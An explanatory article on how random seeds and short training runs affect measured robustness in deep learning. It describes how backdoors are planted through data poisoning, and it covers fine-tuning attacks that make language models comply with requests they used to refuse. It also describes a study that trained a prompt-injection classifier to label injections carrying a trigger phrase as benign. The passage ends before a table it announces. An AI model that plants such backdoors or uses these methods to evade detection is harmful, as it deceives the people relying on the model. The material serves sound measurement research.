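# Single-seed and short-training experiments in deep learning: what they can show about robustness

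## How a robustness experiment produces its numbers

Robustness, in deep learning, is the degree to which a neural network keeps giving the right output when somebody tampers with its inputs, training data or weights. Researchers can rarely deduce it from a network's design, so they measure it by training a network, attacking it, and counting how often the attack works. The count depends on the attack and defence under study, but also on the many random draws made in training and on when training stops. Many papers nonetheless rely on a single training run, with one random seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator), stopped after a few passes through the data. Whether such a run can show that one attack or defence beats another depends on where the randomness enters and on what the researchers claim.

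### One run from start to finish

One example is a backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network classifies ordinary images correctly, but gives the attacker's chosen answer, say "truck", whenever the image contains a trigger such as a small coloured patch. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 backdoor attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections.

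The experimenter first poisons the data. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, one of five that Wu and colleagues tried, the experimenter stamps the patch on 500 training images and relabels them "truck". The experimenter usually picks these images at random, and the selection affects the result. Wu and colleagues note that attack performance often fluctuates widely when researchers repeat an attack. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) presents a method that exploits this dependence by poisoning selected images instead of random ones.

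Next the program fills the network's weights with random numbers, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. Training runs in epochs, each a complete pass through the training set. At the start of an epoch the program shuffles the images and splits them into small batches. After each batch it adjusts every weight a little, in the direction that lowers the error on that batch. The program may also randomly crop or mirror an image before feeding it to the network, a step called data augmentation. Some networks use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

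At the end of training, and often at intervals during it, the program saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment. The experimenter then runs the checkpoint on the 10,000 unmodified test images. The share it classifies correctly is its clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 93.65% for PreAct-ResNet18, a common image network, trained without poison. The experimenter also stamps the patch on test images, and the share of these classified as "truck" is the attack success rate (ASR). A run is one training from one seed, together with its evaluation.

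The test images are also a sample, so the measured accuracy depends partly on which images were drawn. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that a binomial model describes this noise well. If a network answers correctly with probability $p$ and the test has $n$ independent items, the measured share of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, that is 0.3 percentage points. For an attack success rate near 50% on 100 prompts, a common size in language-model studies, it is 5 points.

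### What a seed fixes

Some programs use a single seed for every random draw, while others use separate seeds for different kinds of draws. For example, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses one seed for a language model's initial weights and another for the order of its data, so that either can be changed without changing the other.

| Random source | Where it enters | Does a seed fix it? |
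|---|---|---|
| Choice of poisoned examples | Before training | Yes, if the poisoning code has a seed |
| Initial weights | Start of training | Yes |
| Data order | Every epoch | Yes |
| Augmentation and dropout | Every batch | Yes, if every library involved has a seed |
| GPU arithmetic | Every step | No; software can only switch the variation off |
| The attack's own random start | Evaluation | Yes, often through a separate seed |
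| Sample of test inputs | Before the experiment | Usually the dataset's makers fixed it once for everybody |

Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the pieces can change from one run to the next. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official note for a widely used deep-learning library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed.

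Training magnifies rounding errors. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice with every source of randomness held equal, changing only one initial weight between runs, by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three epochs, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. After all 500 epochs, the networks still differed but had similar accuracies of 90.12% and 90.0%. Ordinary GPU noise is enough to start this process. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with all else held constant repeated exactly on a CPU, but their weights diverged within 100 steps on a GPU.

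### Attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The kind of attack determines what counts as an attempt and as a success.

For a backdoor with target class $t$, write $f$ for the trained network, $T(x_i)$ for test input $x_i$ with the trigger added, and $y_i$ for its true class. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_i\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x_i))=t}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } y_i\neq t}.$$

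The condition $y_i\neq t$ excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. *BITE* (2022), a study of backdoors in text classifiers, follows the same convention. On CIFAR-10, the condition keeps 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. Without it, if the target class were truck, a network with no backdoor that recognised 90% of real trucks would have an ASR of about 9%. The training run meant to plant the backdoor is called the installation, and it can fail. If ASR is low before anyone applies a defence, a low ASR afterwards is no evidence that the defence works.

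When the attack alters inputs, the training data are clean, and the attacker changes each test image slightly, within a stated limit, to make the network misclassify it. Experimenters commonly attack only the images that the network classified correctly before the change. In that case, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times $(1-\text{ASR})$, where ASR is the attack success rate. A network with 90% clean accuracy and an ASR of 40% has 54% accuracy under attack.

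Language models raise a further difficulty, because success means that the model complied with a harmful request, and somebody or something has to judge that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much hangs on the judge and on the counting. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

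where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two models both have $\alpha=0.5$ and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge errs in different directions. As for the counting, they revisit a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

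Chouldechova and colleagues restrict their analysis to attacks by prompting. A fine-tuning attack includes its own training run, in which the attacker trains the model further, often on a small set of examples, until it complies with requests it used to refuse. ASR is then the share of test requests that the retrained model fulfils. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Its seed typically sets the starting values of one of those matrices and the order of the examples, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026). Sampling more responses from one retrained model does not average out the variation due to the seed.

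### Robust accuracy and certified robustness

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every alteration in an allowed set. In its main set for CIFAR-10, each colour value of each pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images, is not a substitute for robust accuracy. In the public RobustBench ranking, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy, while an early network trained on images already under attack (adversarial training) has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy.

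Nobody can try every alteration, and finding the exact figure is computationally intractable in general. Experimenters therefore run an attack and report the network's accuracy under it, which equals or overstates the true value. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image step by step in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the attack starts from a random point inside the set and then takes 20 deterministic steps. An attack from a bad starting point can miss a weakness, so the study ran three starts per image and kept the worst outcome for its robustness figures. The effect of the start can be small. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), rerunning the same attack on the same model changed robust accuracy by about 0.05 points, and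 increasing the number of starts from 5 to 20 lowered it by about 0.2 points.

A verifier works from the other side. It computes limits on the network's outputs over the whole allowed set and certifies an input if the correct class stays ahead of all others throughout. One quick method, described by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, carries an upper and a lower limit for every pixel through the network layer by layer. The resulting box contains every output the network could produce and others that it could not. For that reason a verifier can fail to certify an input that is in fact safe, and *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) stresses that the certified share reflects the tightness of the verifier as well as the network. For one network, one test set and one allowed set,

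$$\text{certified}\;\leq\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\leq\;\text{accuracy under attack}\;\leq\;\text{clean accuracy}.$$

Backdoor researchers sometimes use "robust accuracy" differently. Wu and colleagues define it as the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the network assigns to their original class. This share can stay low after a defence has reduced ASR if the network now assigns the inputs to a class that is neither the original nor the attacker's target.

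### Stopping short and stopping early

The learning rate sets the size of each weight adjustment, and the learning-rate schedule is the plan for changing it during training. Summers and Dinneen raised the rate to 0.40 over three epochs, then lowered it along a cosine curve until epoch 500. Lowering the rate towards the end of training, called annealing, usually makes accuracy higher and more stable, because the weights keep jumping around until the adjustments are small enough to let them settle.

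Truncated training stops at a small, fixed budget, before the measured quantities have settled or before the learning-rate schedule has finished. If the Summers and Dinneen run were stopped at epoch 30, its learning rate would still be about 99% of its peak. An experimenter can instead compress the schedule so that annealing finishes by epoch 30, but clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) may still be changing when training stops, possibly at different rates.

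Early stopping differs from truncated training, which ends when the budget runs out. In early stopping, the experimenter continues training, scores the checkpoints on held-out data, and keeps the one with the best score. If the experimenter chooses the checkpoint by its score on the final test set, the reported score is biased upward, because part of it is due to chance and will not carry over to new inputs.

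### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

Suppose the run on CIFAR-10 ends with an ASR of 91%. "This network answers 'truck' to 91% of images with the patch" is a claim about one trained model. "This attack achieves 91% on networks of this type" is a claim about a method, and covers every network that the same procedure might have produced. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, call the two objects the artifact and the procedure. Most findings about BERT, an influential language model from Google, rested on a few released checkpoints, so they trained it 25 times over with different initial weights and data orders. If $\hat{L}(S_j)$ is the measured score of the model from seed $S_j$, their estimate for the procedure is the average over $n_s$ seeds,

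$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat{L}(S_j).$$

With $n_s=1$ the formula still returns a number, but nothing in the data shows how far another seed would have landed from it.

*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part that remains when the trained model is fixed and a part that comes from differences between training runs. A bigger test set shrinks only the first part. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls confusing the two parts "pseudoreplication" and gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) likewise treats twenty checkpoints saved along one run as repeated measurements of that run, and counts only runs from different seeds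 as replications.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, shows the mistake. At seed 42, the team's error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew. One step in that fall had a confidence interval (a range meant to cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions) that excluded zero. The team then trained with new seeds, and the average errors at the different sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407. The team had read the interval as evidence about training-set size, but it described how the scores of the seed-42 networks might shift with other test items, and it was correct about that.

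### Repeating a result and reproducing a conclusion

Researchers use "reproducible" in two senses, one of which is exact repetition: running the same code with the same seed and getting the same numbers. On one machine with one software release, careful seeding and PyTorch's deterministic mode can often achieve this, though training may run more slowly. Recent engineering has also made it possible across different machines. Donaghy and colleagues released a language model of 1.6 billion parameters, and outsiders can recompute every step of its training bit for bit on different hardware. *CertiSum* (2026) does the same for low-precision training across AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often faster than conventional 16-bit training. An auditor can use exact repetition to check that a published model came from the declared data and that nobody inserted a backdoor during training.

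Reproducing a conclusion means running the experiment with new seeds and finding that the same method still comes out ahead. Repeating the experiment with the same seed is no substitute, because on deterministic software ten runs with seed 42 give the same number ten times. If that seed happened to favour the new defence, all ten runs will favour it.

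## How much accuracy and robustness change when only the seed changes

Seed variance is how much a result varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Researchers measure it by repeating the same training procedure many times with different seeds. They did this first for clean accuracy, then more recently and less often for robustness, where some found a far wider spread.

### Clean accuracy across many seeds

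Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, spending 30 seconds on each. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best seed reached 90.83% and the worst 89.01%, a gap that reviewers would readily accept as a publishable improvement. Two random seeds would typically differ by only about 0.3 points. With 500 seeds and twice the training time, the mean rose to 90.70% and the standard deviation was 0.20 points.

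On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Picard could run only 50 seeds for each of three models. The standard deviations in accuracy were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the best and worst seeds were less than half a point apart. These figures probably understate the variation, because every run of a model started from the same pretrained weights, except for a new last layer. Picard worried more that researchers unintentionally select favorable seeds, since major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and each team tries many small variations before submitting.

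Bouthillier and colleagues found that results varied most when they redrew the data, so that each run trained and tested on different examples. They took five tasks, including CIFAR-10, image segmentation and two language tasks, and drew 200 new seeds for one source of randomness at a time. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data, and about as much as a new data order. The search for good training settings, which most papers perform once, added about as much variance as the initial weights. Repeating a run with new seeds on a fixed data split therefore leaves out a good part of the uncertainty about the method.

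The biggest recent study, Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring deep learning performance* (2026), ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each. It uses "robustness" to mean a small spread between seeds, and it does not test attacks. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the best and worst seeds was 11.04 points after 10 epochs and 1.18 points after 200. But for Autoformer, a network that forecasts time series, the gap between the best and worst forecasting errors tripled from the first epoch to the tenth, and the average error rose. Among image classifiers, the study found no reliable link between high average accuracy and a small spread.

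### Runs that share a seed

Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, compared groups of 16 training runs whose seeds varied with groups of 16 whose seeds were fixed. When the seeds varied, LeNet5, a small digit classifier, failed to learn in 4 of 16 runs, and its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. None of its fixed-seed runs failed, presumably because they all started from the same workable weights.

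For larger networks, fixing the seeds made almost no difference to how much accuracy varied. The accuracy of WRN-28-10, an image network with 36 million weights, varied by up to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) when the seeds changed and by up to 2.9 points, from 77.3% to 80.2%, when they were fixed. The remaining variation came from the software and the GPU. Besides the changing order of additions, Pham and colleagues point to two other causes. Parallel loading can deliver the images in a different order. The library also times several algorithms for each operation at the start of a run and uses the fastest, which may differ between runs.

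Changing only the seed can reverse a comparison between two networks. In one example, a 56-layer network averaged 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a 38-layer network averaged 90.3%. But the deeper network's worst run reached 90.4% and the shallower network's best run reached 91.4%, so a researcher who ran each network once could have wrongly concluded that the shallower one was more accurate.

In a follow-up, Pham, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the same test to adversarial training. They used *DEVIATE*, a tool that repeats training runs automatically, to train a 32-layer network eight times with a fixed seed on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM shifts every colour value once, by the full allowed amount, in the direction that raises the error. Clean accuracy differed by up to 2.0 points between runs, and accuracy under FGSM by up to 5.1.

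The 5.1 figure calls for caution because these networks were not robust. They averaged 93.6% accuracy on attacked images and 87.8% on clean ones, whereas an effective attack should lower accuracy. Against the stronger PGD attack, every network scored below 0.1%. The experiment shows that accuracy against a weak attack can vary more than clean accuracy, but it doesn't show how much robust accuracy varies in networks that can withstand a strong attack.

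### How a tiny difference grows

Suppose two runs are identical until a rounding error changes one weight in one of them by a hundred-millionth. On the next batch, the two networks give slightly different outputs, so training adjusts all their weights slightly differently. The difference then shrinks or grows, depending on the shape of the error surface (the error as a function of the weights).

Write $\delta$ for the difference between the runs in one direction, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $h$ for the curvature of the surface in that direction. One step of plain gradient descent changes the difference to about

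$$\delta_{\text{new}}\approx(1-\eta h)\,\delta.$$

The runs move closer together where the surface curves gently upward, because the factor lies between 0 and 1. They move apart where it curves downward, or upward so steeply that $\eta h$ exceeds 2, because the factor's absolute value is then greater than 1. If the difference grows by 10% a step, a gap of $10^{-8}$ reaches 1 after about 190 steps, which is less than two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500 images.

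Small differences between runs grow mainly at the start of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that extremely small changes reliably make two otherwise identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that the effect weakens rapidly as training continues. The diverging runs then settle in distinct minima of the error surface. One of their tests mixes the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. If the error rises at intermediate mixtures, a barrier separates the two solutions.

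After long training, networks differ by about the same amount whatever was varied between runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and trained for 128 epochs. The changed and unchanged networks gave different predictions on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks from entirely different seeds. In another experiment, with 4,000 runs of 64 epochs per setting, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.160 when the weights, data order and augmentation all varied. Fixing two of the three seeds therefore barely reduces the variation in accuracy between long runs, although after 4 epochs it reduced the standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.38.

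### The case that lucky seeds do not matter

Picard concluded from the stable spread after convergence that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by training a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points.

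Jordan's explanation is that every network finds the same images easy and the same images hard, and that each hard image goes right or wrong almost independently of the others. One test image came out right in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two were independent, both would come out right in 21.97% of runs, and the observed share was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. With $n$ images and independent errors, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs is

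$$\text{SD}_{\text{flips}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}.$$

This gives 0.145 points for the 64-epoch runs, compared with an observed 0.149. An image that every network classifies correctly adds nothing to the sum, so the result never exceeds the binomial value for the average accuracy, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and is usually well below it.

Subtracting the variance due to flips from the observed variance estimates how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. For networks trained for 64 epochs, the estimated standard deviation is 0.033 points. Nearly all the spread that alarmed Picard would then be noise from a finite test set, and retraining until a good score appears would not improve accuracy on new images. Such noise could also explain much of the 2.9-point spread for WRN-28-10. Pham and colleagues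 tested on 2,500 images, where flips alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points at 80% accuracy, and they observed a standard deviation of 0.7.

For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived a formula that estimates the variance in test accuracy between runs without repeating the training. If the networks are calibrated as a group (for example, 30% of the images that 30% of the networks label "cat" are cats), the variance is about the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of test images. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured spread across 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10. For a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

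The argument has limits, and Jordan documents several:

- After 4 epochs of training, flips accounted for a standard deviation of 0.22 points and the observed value was 0.56. Most of the spread came from real differences between networks.
- Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the observed standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168, but raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold.
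- When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points. For the smaller version it was 0.21.
- For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

The result for sketches bears most directly on robustness, because an attacker also shows the network images unlike those it trained on, and on such images the runs really differ in quality. Accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles, so a run that is accurate on one kind of unfamiliar image may not be accurate on another.

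### Corrupted images

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) presents a method for making networks resistant to corruptions such as noise and blur, and reports results for eight seeds. Clean ImageNet accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test photographs, ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. ImageNet-C derives from 50,000 photographs, so if each photograph's result flipped between right and wrong independently of the others, that could account for a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

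The paper also tested the same eight networks on ImageNetV2-C, which applies corruptions to a different collection of photographs. The seeds ranked in the same order, apart from two that tied. The network that scored best on the first collection (37.6%) scored 28.9% on the second, and the worst (34.2%) scored 25.8%. Clean accuracy showed almost no such agreement between the two halves of Jordan's test set. Eight runs of one method are a small sample, but in these runs a lucky seed did produce a network that was more robust on new images.

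In *Suppress and Diversify*, all eight seeds beat the only baseline figure reported, 32.9%, but the gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points depending on the seed. The paper describes the variance as minimal and the gain as stable, yet a single run could have made the improvement look either modest or large.

The attack's random choices have little effect on measured robustness. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with four seeds on each of four trained models, and robust accuracy barely changed.

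### Certified robustness over ten seeds

The widest spread so far comes from certified robustness, the share of inputs that a verifier can prove safe. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using seeds 10, 20, ..., 100. They trained ten more to detect frost on patches of Martian ground, using Mars Frost images from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that they shrank to MNIST's size and converted to greyscale. All the networks had four layers and were trained without attacked images or a loss term that rewards certifiability.

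Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on Mars Frost. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won the field's annual competition since 2021, on each network with the first 100 test images from its dataset, allowing five minutes per attempt. They repeated this for several perturbation limits $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel.

The MNIST networks averaged 99.468% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At $\varepsilon=0.007$ the verifier certified 54.3% of inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of about 83 points between the best and worst seeds. On Mars Frost the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for certified robustness. Le and Cao compare these spreads with the gains in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence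 interval.

They also split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' certified counts on one half with their counts on the other, as Jordan did for accuracy. The table shows their results and the largest standard deviation that independent flips could produce at each average.

| Dataset | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Mean certified (%) | SD across seeds (points) | Most that flips allow (points) | Correlation between halves |
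|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.416 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.455 |
| Mars Frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.576 |
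| Mars Frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 |

### Why robustness can vary more than accuracy

An input's safety margin is the smallest change to it that would alter the network's answer. Robust accuracy at a limit $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs that are correctly classified and have a margin larger than $\varepsilon$. If many margins are close to $\varepsilon$, a small shift in all of them can change robust accuracy a lot without changing clean accuracy.

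In an invented example, three networks trained from different seeds all classify the same 100 inputs correctly. Network B's margins are spread evenly between 0.0050 and 0.0090. Each input's margin is 10% smaller in network A and 10% larger in network C. A perfect verifier would certify the following numbers of inputs.

| Network | Range of margins | Correct without attack | Certified at 0.003 | Certified at 0.007 | Certified at 0.012 |
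|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0045–0.0081 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| B | 0.0050–0.0090 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0.0055–0.0099 | 100 | 100 | 66 | 0 |

At limits of 0.003 and 0.012, the three networks look identical, but at 0.007, in the middle of the margins, they are 35 points apart. The MNIST results show the same pattern, with the largest spread at the limit where about half the inputs pass. Le and Cao chose limits in the range where the average certified share falls from high to low, which is where a shared shift in the margins has the greatest effect.

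The shift has to be common to most inputs. If a new seed enlarged some margins and shrank others at random, the crossings in the two directions would largely cancel, and the spread would stay under the ceiling for flips. In the example, a standard deviation of 28.9 points requires the margins of a whole network to vary by about 17% from seed to seed. A plausible cause is variation in how steeply the network's outputs change with the input. A margin is roughly the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, divided by how fast that lead falls as the input changes. If a seed made the outputs steeper without a matching increase in the lead, nearly all the margins would shrink together.

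*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained MNIST networks with five seeds and measured how far an image must move before the network's answer changes. This distance varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed, so the study used one seed for each of its CIFAR-10 models. Using one seed is reasonable for describing typical distances, but it would be risky for estimating a certified share. In the example above, the seeds also differ less than the images do, yet the share still changes by 35 points.

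### How much of the certified spread is real

The MNIST networks really did differ in how many inputs the verifier could certify. The standard deviation of 28.9 points is nearly six times the 5 points that independent flips can produce on 100 inputs. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but even the lower end of an approximate 95% confidence interval is about 20 points. Across networks, the number of certified digits in the first 50 was also positively correlated with the number in the second 50.

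This calculation also allows a fairer comparison with accuracy than setting 28.9 directly against 0.057. The direct comparison is uneven because Le and Cao measured accuracy on the full test set but certified robustness on 100 images, and because accuracies near 99.5% have little room to vary. For MNIST accuracy on 10,000 images, flips allow a variation of at most 0.073 points, so the observed 0.057 is within what chance allows. Certified robustness varied several times more than chance allows on 100 images.

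Mars Frost gives a weaker result. At five of the six limits, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and flips could account for 4.2 to 5.0 of that. The correlation between halves, $r$, gives another estimate, because about $2r/(1+r)$ of the variance over all 100 images reflects consistent differences between networks. At a limit of 0.0006, $r$ was 0.311, which gives 47%, so chance could explain around half of the variance. At 0.0009, where the standard deviation was 11.8 points, the share was 85%. These percentages are very uncertain because there were only ten networks. A measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. The standard deviation of 11.8 is also probably somewhat too high, because it was the largest of six results.

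Le and Cao conclude that nobody should pick the most certifiable seed, because that treats the seed as a setting to tune and the advantage may disappear on new data. They are right about claims about a method. But a company that intends to deploy one particular network could choose the most certifiable of ten on one set of inputs and verify it again on a fresh set. The MNIST correlations suggest that the network would keep most of its advantage, though on Mars Frost it might lose much of it.

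The stopping rule raises a more serious problem. Training ended when test accuracy reached a threshold, so different seeds may have trained for different numbers of epochs, which Le and Cao do not report. Training usually continues to change the outputs after accuracy levels off, because it can still reduce the error by making correct answers more confident, and this can change the margins too. A network that stopped early and one that stopped late might therefore differ in nearly all their margins at once, which would produce a large spread. The learning rate may also have differed, because it fell to 30% of its value every 30 epochs. A network that reached the threshold in epoch 25 would have trained without any reduction, while one that took 35 epochs would have had one.

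The stopping rule also kept accuracy within a narrow band by design, which exaggerates how much more certified robustness varies than accuracy. The 28.9-point spread reflects the combined effect of seed and stopping time. Training all ten networks for the same number of epochs, through a complete learning-rate schedule, would show how much of the spread comes from the seed alone.

Part of the spread may come from some networks being harder to verify than others, because an input counted as uncertified when the verifier ran out of time, even if it was safe. The figure also may not carry over to research on certified robustness, which generally trains networks for certifiability and tests them at much larger limits, commonly 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST. Such training is designed to push margins outward and might make them more uniform from seed to seed. Le and Cao's experiment cannot show whether it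 does, because it included no networks trained this way.

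## How backdoor success changes when only the seed changes

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) can vary across seeds by half a point or less, or by as much as 60 points. It varies little when the network learns the trigger easily, and much more when the trigger is hard to learn or there are barely enough poisoned examples.

### Four attacks over five seeds

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten backdoor attacks leave in images and networks. They trained each configuration once for their main results, then repeated four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more seeds, poisoning 5% of the training images. The four were BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image; Blend, which mixes in a faint second image; BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels; and WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

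For BadNets, Blend and BppAttack, clean accuracy and ASR varied by less than 0.5 points across the five seeds. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of its five networks had noticeably weaker backdoors. The main results give WaNet an ASR of 98.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show that ASR could be 35 points lower with another seed. Changing the target class moved ASR by less than one point for all four attacks, so varying the target class instead of the seed would have made WaNet look stable.

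The three stable attacks had ASRs of 99.8% to 100% in the main results, which left almost no room for variation. When Tajalli and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the images, BppAttack's ASR was 69.5%, but they did not repeat that run with other seeds. Their check shows that these attacks are stable when their ASRs are close to 100%, but it gives little evidence about whether they are stable with less poison.

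### Eleven installations of WaNet

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran the WaNet attack with eleven seeds in *TARE*, an audit of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. They used BackdoorBench and poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10. Eight runs reached attack success rates of 93.8% to 98.8%, but seeds 3, 8 and 10 reached only 64.1%, 36.9% and 75.1%. The BadNets attack installed its backdoor with all eleven seeds.

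The three weak networks had normal clean accuracy, between 89.5% and 90.7%, so only a test with the trigger could reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues had earlier relied on a single WaNet run with seed 0. The backdoor does install with that seed, which they put down to luck.

A shortage of poisoned images is an unlikely cause, since 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. The learning rate may matter more. BackdoorBench keeps it constant for WaNet, and when Xu and colleagues lowered it towards the end of training, the backdoor installed with all eleven seeds. Tajalli and colleagues also lowered the learning rate, in two steps, but two of their five WaNet networks still had weak backdoors, although they were trained on half as many poisoned images. Lowering the learning rate may therefore make WaNet more reliable without guaranteeing that it installs. Both studies used BackdoorBench's version of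 WaNet, so some of the instability could come from that implementation.

### Adding poisoned examples one at a time

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tracked a backdoor from hardly working to nearly always working. Lelle used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to label prompts as benign or as injection attacks, which try to hijack an AI system with hidden instructions. The attacker wanted the model to label any injection containing the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. Lelle added varying numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 60 injections.

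In a first sweep with one seed, ASR was at most 1.7% with up to 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25 or 50. Lelle notes that one seed is not enough to distinguish a sharp transition from a gradual one with large seed variance. Lelle then trained three seeds at each count from 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation possible if each of the 60 test prompts flipped independently between runs.

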